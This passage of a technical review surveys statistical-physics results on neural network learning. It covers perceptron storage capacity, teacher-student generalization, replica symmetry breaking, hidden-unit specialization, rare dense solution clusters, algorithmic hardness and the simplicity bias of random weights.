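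Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions using computer arithmetic with strict bounds on every rounding error. This completes the proof of Krauth and Mézard's prediction and places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The theorem holds for Gaussian inputs and for inputs of ±1. Two AI systems, Fable 5 and Codex, did most of the work. But the capacity is only one point on the entropy curve. Talagrand's proof of the entropy formula, which Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues describe in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, applies only at small loads.

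Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for learning from a teacher in a broad class of single-layer models, including the perceptron with either kind of weights. They also proved that the overlap between a random solution and the teacher settles on one value at almost every load, and that the formula gives the lowest achievable test error. They computed the thresholds numerically, without strict bounds on the error. Their proof relies on the symmetry between the teacher and a random solution, which requires the student to use the same prior and the same kind of labeling rule as the teacher.

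### Noisy labels and unrealizable rules

A rule is unrealizable if no setting of the student's weights reproduces it. Noise in the labels has a similar effect. Zhong adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the teacher's weighted sum before taking its sign. A student with overlap r then disagrees with the noisy label with probability arccos(r/√(1 + σ²))/π. If σ = 0.5, even an exact copy of the teacher disagrees with about 15% of the labels. With enough examples, no student fits them all, so the version space is empty and the Gibbs learner has nothing to draw from.

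Physicists therefore replace the requirement of a perfect fit with a penalty. Each weight setting has a probability proportional to its prior measure times e^(−E/T), where E is its number of training errors and T is the temperature. At T = 0.5, each additional error makes a setting about 7.4 times less likely. In the limit as T goes to zero, only the settings with the fewest errors have nonzero probability. If some settings fit perfectly, this limit is the Gibbs learner. Seung and colleagues assumed a random training process that produces this distribution, so their results at nonzero temperature describe an idealized noisy learner.

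For unrealizable rules, Seung and colleagues found that raising the temperature does not necessarily raise the test error. A student with the fewest training errors may have fitted the noise. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* gives an example in which the teacher's output is noisy, with a temperature of 1. With many examples, a random student from the distribution generalizes best at a temperature of about 0.61. The average of the students does best at a temperature of 1, where the student and teacher temperatures match and the teacher is again like a random student. The best temperature is lower for a single student because it also has random scatter from the draw, which cooling reduces.

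The choice of temperature matters when predicting training from volume. Urbanczik notes that the best temperature depends on both the load and the noise level, and a learner may not know how noisy its labels are.

### When one overlap is not enough

Replica symmetry describes the settings in the distribution by a single overlap, which works if nearly all pairs of random settings are equally similar. Suppose instead that the settings form two clusters of equal volume, with an overlap of 0.9 within a cluster and 0.3 between clusters. Half of all pairs then have an overlap of 0.9 and half have 0.3. The average is 0.6, but no pair has that overlap, and a formula based on it would give the wrong volume.

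Replica symmetry breaking occurs when a single overlap cannot describe every pair of replicas. The calculation then sorts the replicas into groups, with one overlap for pairs in the same group and a lower one for pairs in different groups. If the clusters of solutions form larger clusters, the calculation needs more levels of grouping, each of which adds unknowns to the saddle-point equations.

For the perceptron with continuous weights, replica symmetry begins to fail when no setting of the weights fits all the data. Urbanczik reports that it is wrong for random labels above two examples per weight if one looks for the settings with the fewest errors. It is also wrong for noisy teachers at low enough temperatures, once perfect solutions have disappeared. Seung and colleagues found that some unrealizable rules have spin-glass phases, in which high barriers separate many equally good minima.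 Spin glasses are disordered magnets, which have many such minima.

Replica symmetry can hold even when the version space is in separate pieces. Benatti and colleagues study a perceptron whose output alternates as the weighted sum grows. Its version space is disconnected, but they still use a single overlap to describe its typical solutions. If there are so many pieces that two random solutions almost never fall in the same one, nearly all pairs can be equally similar. The overlap then gives the correct volume and test error of a random solution, but it cannot show whether a training algorithm that takes small steps could get from one solution to another.

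## Networks with hidden units and competing kinds of solution

A perceptron classifies an example correctly only if its weighted sum has the right sign. In a network with hidden units, different combinations of hidden outputs can produce the same final output, so the version space can contain different kinds of solution. Physicists have calculated which kind occupies more of its volume.

### One piece of volume for each internal representation

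Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, studied networks in which K hidden perceptrons each read a separate set of N/K inputs. A fixed rule combines their outputs, by majority vote in a committee machine and by multiplication in a parity machine. The parity machine therefore outputs −1 when an odd number of hidden units output −1. With three hidden units, four of the eight combinations of hidden outputs give +1 in each machine. The committee machine outputs +1 for + + +, + + −, + − + and − + +, and the parity machine does so for + + +, + − −, − + − and − − +.

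The internal representation of a data set lists the output of every hidden unit on every example. Every solution produces exactly one internal representation, so the version space splits into one piece per representation, and the solution volume is the sum of the pieces' volumes. Within a piece, each hidden unit solves an ordinary perceptron problem with the listed outputs as labels. Each piece is therefore convex, like the version space of a perceptron.

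In a parity machine the pieces never touch, because crossing the border of a piece changes one hidden output on one example, which reverses the network's answer and makes it wrong. In a committee of three hidden units, changing the hidden outputs from + + + to + + − doesn't change the majority, so neighbouring pieces can join into a larger connected region.

With three hidden units there are 4^P possible internal representations of P examples. All of them occur as long as each hidden perceptron has fewer than two examples per input, its storage capacity. With K hidden units, this means fewer than 2/K examples per weight. At higher loads many pieces are empty, and most of the others may contribute little. If ten pieces each fill 10⁻³ of weight space and a thousand each fill 10⁻⁶, the ten hold 91% of the volume. To count the pieces that make up most of the volume, Monasson and Zecchina raise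 the volume of each piece to a power r and add the results. At r = 1 the sum is the ordinary solution volume, and as r goes to zero it approaches the number of non-empty pieces. The count they want comes from how the sum changes near r = 1.

For random labels, this number grows exponentially with N over a wide range of loads. Two random solutions then almost never have the same internal representation, so a single overlap still gives the right total volume, as it does for the perceptron with an alternating output. A second, larger overlap describes solutions in the same piece. With three hidden units, the single-overlap calculation is valid up to 3.2 examples per weight for the parity machine and 1.8 for the committee. Above these loads the pieces gather into a few large regions, and replica symmetry breaks. The estimated storage capacities are about 5 examples per weight for the parity machine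 and 3 for the committee. In *Analytical and Numerical Study of Internal Representations in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Cocco, Monasson and Zecchina repeated the analysis for parity machines with ±1 weights and found very good agreement with simulations.

The pieces also affect what a network learns from a teacher. When K is large, a typical parity machine that fits the data predicts new examples no better than chance until α, the number of examples per weight, reaches about log₂ K. Until then, exponentially many pieces remain, and solutions outside the teacher's piece have no overlap with the teacher. Above that value, only the teacher's piece is left, and the error falls as 0.62/α, as it does for a perceptron. In a committee machine, solutions in different pieces still resemble the teacher, so the error declines smoothly, as about 1.25/α. *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large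 Committee–Machines* (Monasson and Zecchina, 1995) shows that a single piece remains once α reaches about K. The error should then cross over to 0.62/α.

### When the units of a committee specialize

In these networks no two hidden units share an input. If all the hidden units of a committee instead receive the same N inputs, they are interchangeable. A student can then imitate its teacher in two ways. Each student unit can match one particular teacher unit, or each can resemble every teacher unit slightly and to the same degree. Physicists call the change from the second state to the first the specialization transition.

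The calculation is simplest when K is large but much smaller than N. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, note that the formulas in this limit resemble those for a single-layer network. Let Δ be the amount by which a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit exceeds its overlap with the other teacher units, so Δ is zero without specialization.

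The sum of the teacher's K weight vectors is a single vector with N components, so the student can learn it from a number of examples proportional to N. This is a small fraction of the number of weights, NK. At one example per weight the student already knows the sum, and each of its units has an overlap of about (1 − Δ)/K with every teacher unit other than its own. The outputs of two units with overlap q have a correlation of (2/π) arcsin q. Adding up all pairs of student and teacher units gives the correlation between the total votes of the two committees:

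R = (2/π)(arcsin Δ + 1 − Δ)

The typical entropy per weight is then

φ = max over Δ of { ½[Δ + ln(1 − Δ)] − α⟨h(p)⟩ }

This is the perceptron formula for learning from a teacher, except that p = H(z√(R/(1 − R))) depends on R. The first term now accounts for the volume lost by requiring every student unit to resemble its teacher unit. The test error of a random solution is arccos(R)/π.

Without specialization, R is 2/π and the error is 28% however many examples there are. The majority vote of all such solutions has an error of 21%, as does a single perceptron whose weights are the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. Solving the formula numerically gives a second maximum, at high Δ, once there are about 7.2 examples per weight.

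| Examples per weight (α) | Entropy, unspecialized | Entropy, specialized | Test error, unspecialized | Test error, specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3.00 | no such maximum | 28% | |
| 7.4 | −3.17 | −3.20 | 28% | 21% |
| 8 | −3.43 | −3.39 | 28% | 18% |
| 10 | −4.29 | −3.88 | 28% | 14% |

Physicists usually compare the states' free energies. Free energy here is entropy with the sign reversed, so the state with the lower free energy has more volume. The two states have equal free energy at about 7.7 examples per weight. In a large network, nearly all solutions are unspecialized below this load and specialized above it, and the error of a random solution drops from 28% to about 20% at the transition.

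Both states can exist at the same load because a little specialization lowers the value of the formula. For small Δ, the first term falls by about Δ²/4, while R rises by only Δ³/(3π). At any fixed load, the loss is larger than the gain when Δ is small enough, so the unspecialized state remains a local maximum even when it holds a negligible share of the volume. At eight examples per weight, the value falls to about −3.46 near Δ = 0.6 before it rises to the specialized maximum. An algorithm that changes the weights in small steps may therefore remain in the unspecialized state.

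Rearranging the hidden units barely affects this comparison. With ten hidden units of 1,000 inputs each, it adds 0.0015 to the entropy per weight.

### Wider and deeper networks

In the classic committee machine, the number of hidden units is much smaller than the number of inputs. The 2025 theory of Barbier and colleagues covers networks whose layer widths are proportional to the number of inputs d, trained on a number of examples proportional to d², so the load is still a finite number of examples per weight. The output is a real number with random noise, so the theory scores each setting of the weights by how probable it makes the data instead of requiring a perfect fit. The student has the same architecture as the teacher and is given the noise level and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn.

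Besides using the replica method, the theory assumes that the outputs of the teacher and of several random students on a new input have a joint Gaussian distribution. In a direct test on one trained network, a statistic that summarizes this distribution differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average. The theory also assumes that a student unit can align with only one teacher unit. It allows a wide range of activation functions, which turn a unit's weighted sum into its output, for networks with one hidden layer, but excludes the standard ones for networks with three or more.

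With little data, the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. With more data, the hidden units specialize. They do so together if their connections to the output are equally strong. Otherwise, the units with the strongest connections specialize first, because they affect the output most. When the connections take four equally common values of two different sizes, the units specialize in two transitions. In a network with half as many hidden units as inputs and a tanh activation function, the second transition comes at about ten examples per weight.

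The activation function also affects what a student can learn before specializing. With tanh, the teacher's function has no quadratic part, so the error stays constant until the transition and then drops suddenly. With ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the teacher's function has a quadratic part that the student can learn before the transition.

In networks with two hidden layers, the second layer can't specialize until the layer nearest the input has. The student can partly learn the product of the two layers' weight matrices without learning either matrix. Learning a deeper teacher requires more data.

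One exactly solved case casts some doubt on the predicted phases. For a single hidden layer of units that square their inputs, a rigorous result shows that the network is in the universal phase at every load. When there are fewer hidden units than inputs, the new theory appears to predict specialization instead. Its predicted free entropy is off by at most about 1%, and Barbier and colleagues suspect that numerical error may explain the wrong phase. A formula can therefore estimate the total volume accurately and still predict the wrong kind of solution when the two kinds are nearly equal.

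In most experiments, the researchers used random data and networks with 150 to 300 inputs. They drew students from the predicted distribution with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves through weight space as if the weights were particles with momentum. Runs that started at the teacher's weights closely followed the predicted specialized solution. Starting there requires knowing the teacher's weights, so these runs test the calculation but not whether a learner could find the solution.

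Runs that started from random weights quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stayed there. When the connections to the output took only a few values, the time needed to escape this phase grew exponentially with the number of inputs, even where the specialized solutions had more of the probability. The results were inconclusive when the connections to the output were Gaussian.

Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, behaved in much the same way. With ReLU units, its error stayed for a long time at twice the minimum error in the universal phase. One random draw from that phase would give the same error, because the squared error of a single draw is twice that of the average over all draws. A student with 500 hidden units, learning from a teacher with 100, did about as well as the average of five draws. Barbier and colleagues conclude that Adam is close to a random sampler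 of the unspecialized state. But their evidence is that the test errors match, which could also happen with other distributions over weights, and with tanh units Adam had about half the error of a single draw. Even if Adam does sample the unspecialized state, it does not sample all of weight space in proportion to volume, because the specialized state can have far more volume.

Networks don't have to specialize in every layer to generalize. Yoshino (2023), in *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine*, calculated the solution volume for deep networks of sign units in which each unit reads randomly chosen units in the layer below. The student has the same connections as the teacher, so hidden units cannot be exchanged. When there are many more weights than the data can determine, typical solutions match the teacher near the input and the output but are almost unrelated to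 it in the middle. They still predict new outputs better than chance, however deep the network is. In simulations, a simple Monte Carlo search from random weights reached typical solutions without having to cross barriers. Hidden layers alone therefore do not make the dominant state hard to reach, and the difficulty depends on the particular model.

### Position and meaning in an attention layer

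Language models use attention to combine information from different words. Attention replaces each word's vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sentence. The weights can depend on where the words are or on what they mean. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model in which these two mechanisms compete.

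In the main example, a sentence consists of two random vectors with d components. The student adds a fixed vector p to the first and subtracts it from the second to mark their positions. It then computes the mixing weights from the inner products of the resulting vectors with a single trainable vector Q. The teacher mixes two rules. One depends on the content of the words through a hidden vector Q*, and the other is a fixed table that depends only on position. A parameter ω sets the share of the fixed table.

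The equations have two relevant solutions, a positional one in which Q overlaps with p but not with Q*, and a semantic one in which Q overlaps with Q* but not with p. The positional solution has the lower training loss when there are few examples per dimension, and the semantic one does once that number passes a threshold. The threshold generally rises with ω, because a larger ω makes the dependence on content harder to detect.

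For ω = 0.3, the test error falls noticeably at the threshold where the semantic solution takes over. Below that threshold, the attention layer does worse than a linear model that can use only positions. Above it, the attention layer overtakes the linear model once it has enough data.

This calculation compares the lowest training losses that the two mechanisms reach, including a penalty on large weights, rather than their volumes. The replica version uses the same kind of temperature-dependent distribution as for noisy labels, with the training loss in place of the number of errors, and takes the temperature to zero. At a positive temperature, a region's probability depends on both its loss and its volume. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 per dimension and an entropy of −2.0, and another has a loss of 0.51 and an entropy of −1.9. The second region has more probability at temperatures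 above 0.1, and the first at lower temperatures. As the temperature goes to zero, the probability concentrates on the region with the lowest loss, however small its volume. In the committee machine, by contrast, both kinds of solution fit all the data and differ only in volume.

Cui and colleagues ran gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions, starting each run near the solution they wanted to test, at p or at Q*. The losses and overlaps agreed well with the predictions. In separate runs with Adam from random weights, in 100 dimensions and with two examples per dimension, training could reach either solution. In higher dimensions it reached the semantic solution less often than the positional one, and often reached neither. The loss comparison is also not a theorem, because it assumes replica symmetry, or the convergence of a related algorithm, for a loss that has several minima.

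The same paper describes a small transformer that counts how often each letter occurs in a sequence of 15. The researchers first trained it with either the position information or the letter information removed from the attention layer, then restored the missing weights and continued training. In one version, attention hardly depended on the letters, and in the other, it gave more weight to identical letters. Both versions kept their mechanism after the weights were restored and had nearly perfect test accuracy. The paper does not calculate how much of weight space each mechanism occupies.

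In the solvable models, researchers could compare mechanisms because they could write both down in advance. They knew the teacher's weight vectors, or p and Q*, and could classify any solution by its overlap with them. For the counting transformer, they had to create the two mechanisms by restricting what the network could use, then identify them from the attention weights.

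## Typical solutions and the solutions that algorithms reach

The perceptron with ±1 weights is the clearest known case in which volume predicts the wrong solutions. Almost all of its solutions are isolated, so getting from one to another requires changing a fixed fraction of the weights at once. Simple algorithms still find solutions, but the ones they find are of a very rare kind that have many other solutions nearby and generalize better than a random solution.

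### Why almost every solution is isolated

In the ±1 perceptron, changing even one of the teacher's weights causes so many errors that the examples rule out the settings close to the teacher. According to the annealed calculation, the nearest other solutions differ from the teacher in about 0.2% of the weights with half an example per weight, and in about 1.8% with one example per weight. The teacher is statistically equivalent to a random solution, so a typical solution is isolated too.

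For random labels, where there is no teacher, Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, used the replica method to count the solutions at each distance from a randomly chosen one. At every load they found a gap around the chosen solution that contains no others, and the gap widens as the load grows. They concluded that learning at a fixed load takes time exponential in N, because an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time gets stuck in settings with a few errors. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) compares the landscape to a golf course, where nothing near a hole shows the way to it.

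Proving isolation is harder without a teacher. One can fix a solution and draw data that it fits, but this favours data sets with unusually many solutions. The distortion is harmless in the symmetric perceptron, a variant in which every weighted sum must lie between −κ and κ (in units of its standard deviation), because the number of solutions stays close to its average. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, used this to prove isolation for this variant. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved it for the original perceptron at every load, without comparing random data to data drawn to fit a chosen solution. All but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions are isolated, where c is a positive constant. Solutions with exponentially many others nearby make up an even smaller fraction, exponentially small in N.

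*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports that most solutions are also isolated when each weight can take one of several discrete values instead of two.

### Rare dense clusters

Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that an efficient algorithm finds solutions of the ±1 perceptron at loads below 0.005. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four heuristics that, in simulations, fit random labels up to maximum loads between 0.69 and 0.75, not far below the capacity of 0.833. The heuristics' running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem.

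Baldassi and colleagues found that the solutions these algorithms return are not isolated. Starting from one of them, a random walk that changed one weight at a time and moved only between solutions travelled a distance proportional to N. The number of solutions at such distances also grew exponentially with N.

Baldassi and colleagues used the local entropy to find such solutions by calculation. The local entropy of a solution is the logarithm of the number 𝒩 of solutions that differ from it in at most a fraction d of the weights, divided by the total number of weights N. Suppose a perceptron has e^(0.3N) isolated solutions and one tight cluster of e^(0.1N) solutions. With 1,000 weights, a random solution has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ of belonging to the cluster, so a calculation that counts every solution once misses the cluster. Baldassi and colleagues instead count each solution 𝒩^y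 times. The isolated solutions still contribute e^(0.3N), but the cluster contributes e^((0.1 + 0.1y)N), which is larger once y exceeds 2.

With this reweighting, the replica method finds dense clusters at every load below capacity. Near the centre of a cluster, the local entropy is almost as high as it would be if every setting of the weights were a solution. The dense region shrinks as the load grows. Above about 0.77 examples per weight, the calculation breaks down at some distances because it assumes replica symmetry. Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the clusters break up at this load and become hard to find. The best heuristics stop finding solutions at nearly the same load.

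Solutions can lie close together, even though changing one weight reverses so many outputs, because they fit the training examples with a margin. Suppose there are 10,000 weights, the inputs are ±1, and every training example gives a weighted sum at least 50 on the right side of zero. Each changed weight moves a sum by 2, so any 24 weights can change without causing an error. That makes about 10⁷² other solutions within 24 changes. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, prove that an isolated solution, by contrast, must get at least one example only barely right.

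### How well the dense solutions generalize

When a teacher supplies the labels, the heuristics' solutions have a lower test error than typical solutions. For one heuristic, SBPI, the measured errors closely match those the reweighted calculation predicts for solutions in the densest regions. All of these errors lie between those of the Gibbs learner and the Bayes-optimal vote, so the advantage is less than ten percentage points. The advantage probably arises because a solution with many others around it resembles their average.

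Baldassi and colleagues also trained layered networks with ±1 weights on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With about ten million weights, the networks fitted all the training images and misclassified about 1.25% of the test images. The researchers then took a random walk from the trained network through other networks that also fitted the training images. Networks reached later in the walk generalized worse than the trained network.

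In the perceptron, simulated annealing makes random changes to the weights and gradually becomes stricter about accepting those that add training errors. The time it needs grows exponentially with N. A similar search, guided by an estimate of the local entropy around the current weights instead of the number of errors, found solutions at loads of up to at least 0.65 in nearly linear time.

### What the overlap gap property rules out

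Almost all solutions are isolated, but those in rare clusters are not, so isolation cannot show that every solution is hard to find. The overlap gap property is a condition on all solutions, including those in the rare clusters. In its simplest form, the property holds when no two solutions have an overlap within some intermediate range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, even if they fit two different but correlated data sets.

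Under this condition, any stable algorithm fails, meaning any algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. If we replace a data set piece by piece with an independent one and run the algorithm after each replacement, the overlap between the first output and the current one starts at 1 and ends near 0. Because the overlap changes in small steps, it has to pass through the forbidden range, so the algorithm must fail to find a solution at some step.

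In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) used a version of the overlap gap property for groups of m solutions, which holds when no m solutions have all their pairwise overlaps within a certain range. For small κ, the symmetric perceptron has this property at loads above roughly κ² log₂(1/κ), so stable algorithms fail there. The best algorithm proven to find solutions works up to a load of roughly κ². For κ = 0.01, these loads are about 0.0007 and 0.0001, ignoring constant factors, while solutions exist up to a load of 0.14.

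Abbe, Li and Sly had proved that the symmetric perceptron has a large connected cluster at every load where solutions exist. Gamarnik and colleagues point out that the existence of rare clusters therefore cannot explain why algorithms fail. The two results are compatible because a long chain of neighbouring solutions contains pairs at many different distances but need not contain a large group of solutions that are all equally far apart.

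Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, found the exact limit on what algorithms can achieve when their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data. This class includes many gradient-based methods. The theorem covers perceptrons that score each example by a continuous function, so it doesn't directly establish when an algorithm can get every example right. The relevant solutions form trees that keep branching at ever smaller distances, which gives the idea of a rare dense cluster a precise meaning.

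None of these results covers all efficient algorithms. Gong and colleagues cite optimization problems that have an overlap gap but are still easy to solve. Gong and Li mention random systems of linear equations in binary variables, which Gaussian elimination solves even when the solutions are frozen.

### Where algorithms provably end up

Large clusters of solutions could exist without algorithms finding solutions in them. Gong and colleagues show that in large networks, a stable algorithm returns an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If the algorithm almost always finds some solution, it almost never finds an isolated one. Suppose a stable algorithm reliably found isolated solutions. Its output would barely move after a slight change to the data, so a small region around the old output would have to contain exactly one solution for the new data. But the region can be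 divided into two parts that each have a fair chance of containing a solution. Similar weight settings tend to fit the same data, so both parts would often contain one, which contradicts the region having exactly one solution.

Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, obtained a stronger result for online algorithms, which fix the weights one by one. They choose each weight after seeing only the input components for that weight and the earlier ones. The probability that such an algorithm returns an isolated solution goes to zero as the network grows, however much computing time it has. To reach an isolated solution, it would have to choose the only correct value for each of the last few weights without knowing the input components still to come.

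*The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) proves that the best online algorithm works up to a load between 0.327 and 0.367. This is the highest load at which anyone has proved that an efficient algorithm succeeds with random labels and no margin. The evidence that the four heuristics succeed at twice that load, and that their solutions lie in dense clusters, comes from simulations.

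Nobody has also proved that algorithms stop working exactly where some kind of cluster disappears. Damien Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, calculates that the symmetric perceptron has minima joined by low-loss paths only below a critical load, and proposes that local algorithms train it easily below that load. Some large connected cluster provably exists at every load with solutions, so the criterion must require a stricter kind of connection.

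### When the data determine the answer but algorithms miss it

When a teacher network labels the examples, adding more of them can make the problem harder before making it easier. The heuristics that Baldassi and colleagues tested have trouble both below and above the threshold of 1.245 examples per weight, beyond which only the teacher's own weights fit all the examples.

| Examples per weight | Solutions for a typical data set | Heuristics |
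|---|---|---|
| below about 1 | exponentially many | find solutions better than typical ones |
| about 1 to 1.245 | exponentially many | struggle |
| 1.245 to about 1.5 | the teacher only | struggle |
| above about 1.5 | the teacher only | perform well |

Below the threshold, the likely cause is the loss of the clusters. In the reweighted calculation, the clusters begin to break up at about 1.1 examples per weight, and the densest solutions disappear at about 1.2. Between 1.245 and 1.5, weight settings with high test error still form a local optimum that can trap a search.

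Volume predicts zero test error in this range, but the prediction fails because the algorithms don't reach the one remaining solution. Weights of ±1 can be trained with gradients by adjusting the probability that each weight is +1, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) did in *Statistical mechanics of continual learning*. Their experiments on learning two tasks in succession used up to four examples per weight, well beyond the hard range, so they do not test it.

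### Continuous weights and wide minima

With continuous weights, a network that classifies every training example correctly is almost never isolated, because a small enough change to its weights causes no errors. Solutions differ instead in whether the region around them is wide or narrow. If one wide region fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of weight space and 10⁴⁰ narrow ones fill 10⁻⁸⁰ each, the narrow ones together have 10¹⁰ times as much volume. A random solution would almost certainly come from a narrow region, even though the wide one is the largest.

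Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, describes calculations for one- and two-layer networks in which rare wide minima coexist with many narrow ones. The thesis also studies self-sustaining patterns of activity in random recurrent networks. Dense clusters of these patterns appear once each unit's connection to itself is strong enough, but a simple update rule reaches them only above a second threshold, which depends on network size.

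Deep networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), interprets the resulting noise as a bias towards regions of high local entropy, because noise drives the weights out of narrow minima more quickly than out of wide ones. This interpretation extends the perceptron results to deep networks by analogy.

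*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Two trained networks can often be joined by a path along which the loss stays low. In the paper's experiments, the loss curves more steeply to the sides of the path in the middle than near the ends. Suppose the curvature is four times as high in the middle. If the noise acts like a fixed temperature, the weights spread half as far there in each steep direction, and each such direction halves the probability of being in the middle. With 100 steep directions, the probability falls by a factor of about 10³⁰. A difference in volume can therefore keep the weights near one end even though the path has no barrier of higher loss.

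Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, notes that for ReLU networks with more weights than they need, the usual notion of a flat minimum is not well defined, and the volume of a low-loss region is generally infinite. His simplest example is a network with two weights and the loss (x₁x₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function with zero loss, but the total curvature is 50 times as high at the second point. The region with a loss below 0.01 is a strip of width 0.2/x₁ along the curve x₁x₂ = 1, so its area up to x₁ = X grows as 0.2 ln X, without limit. A Gaussian prior measure makes the volume finite, but the volume then depends on the prior.

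### Total volume or neighbourhood volume

One can take the ±1 perceptron as evidence that volume is a bad guide to training. The Gibbs learner almost always draws an isolated solution, while successful stable and online algorithms almost never return one. The Gibbs learner also has a higher test error than the algorithms that work best.

Volume may still be the right quantity if one measures it around each solution instead of over the whole version space. SBPI's test errors closely match those of the densest solutions, which supports this reading, as does the success of searching by local entropy. But the prior measure does not determine how large a neighbourhood to consider or how strongly to favour dense ones. An algorithm may also be unable to find a large cluster of solutions, since the symmetric perceptron has such clusters at loads where stable algorithms provably fail.

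The choice between total volume and neighbourhood volume matters when solutions of different kinds behave differently on new inputs. In the example with e^(0.3N) isolated solutions and a cluster of e^(0.1N), the isolated solutions have 10⁸⁷ times the total volume for 1,000 weights, but the cluster has the larger neighbourhood volume. Each kind of solution has a share of the total volume, and the shares add up to one. Local entropy describes the surroundings of a single solution, so turning it into a probability for each kind would also require knowing how often training enters each neighbourhood.

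## Which functions fill most of weight space in deep networks

Most of the perceptron and committee calculations use random inputs and a teacher drawn from the same prior as the student. Real tasks are not drawn from a network's prior, so it matters which functions that prior favours. Let P(f) be the share of weight space, measured by the prior, on which a network computes the function f. This is also the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior computes f. The Gibbs learner chooses among the functions that fit the data in proportion to P(f).

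*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) uses a toy example to explain why P(f) can be so uneven. Suppose a computer reads 100 random bits as a program and ignores everything after the first END marker. A program of 20 bits, including the marker, leaves 80 bits free, so about one string in a million starts with it. For a program of 60 bits, the figure is about one in 10¹⁸. Each extra bit halves a program's share of the strings, even though all strings are equally likely. The bias toward short programs would disappear if programs were drawn uniformly from a list that contains each valid program once. In a neural network, the incoming weights of a hidden unit that the next layer ignores are like the bits after the marker, because changing them doesn't change the function.

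### A network with seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting to the function the network computes with it. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and this network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

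Across ten billion random draws of the weights, the most common function took up about 1% of weight space. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. If this rule holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and about 10¹⁹ functions, a tiny fraction of the total, fill half of weight space. But ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolation. Results were similar for Gaussian and uniform weights.

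The common functions were all simple. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead wrote each function as a string of 128 output bits and measured its complexity K with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which splits a string into patterns that have not appeared earlier in it. A repetitive string has few such patterns, so its K is low. K also depends partly on the order of the inputs. A function that copies the first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if the inputs are in numerical order, but an irregular string if they are shuffled. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with P(f).

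A general result about maps from many inputs to fewer outputs suggests an upper bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound does not prove that a network prefers simple functions. It limits how common a complex function can be, while a simple function may still be rare. Its derivation also assumes that the map itself has a short description and does not mainly produce outputs that only look random, as the digits of π do. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition the least understood. For wide random ReLU networks with binary inputs, according to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), there is a proof of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to give simple functions.

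### How strong the bias has to be

Complex functions are so numerous that they can fill most of weight space even if each one is very unlikely. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and each level of complexity has about the same total volume. Suppose P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K). A function of complexity 20 is about 10¹⁹ times as likely as one of complexity 100. But there are 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so their total volume is about 65,000 times that of the functions of complexity 20.

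In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They used the same seven-input problem, with ten layers of tanh units and Gaussian random weights. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the volume was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. A standard deviation of 8 put the network in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Complex functions then filled most of the volume, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

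The researchers then trained both networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the chaotic network generalized much worse. On very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit would do no better than chance on any target. Larger tanh networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, also generalized worse as the researchers increased the number of layers or the spread of the initial weights.

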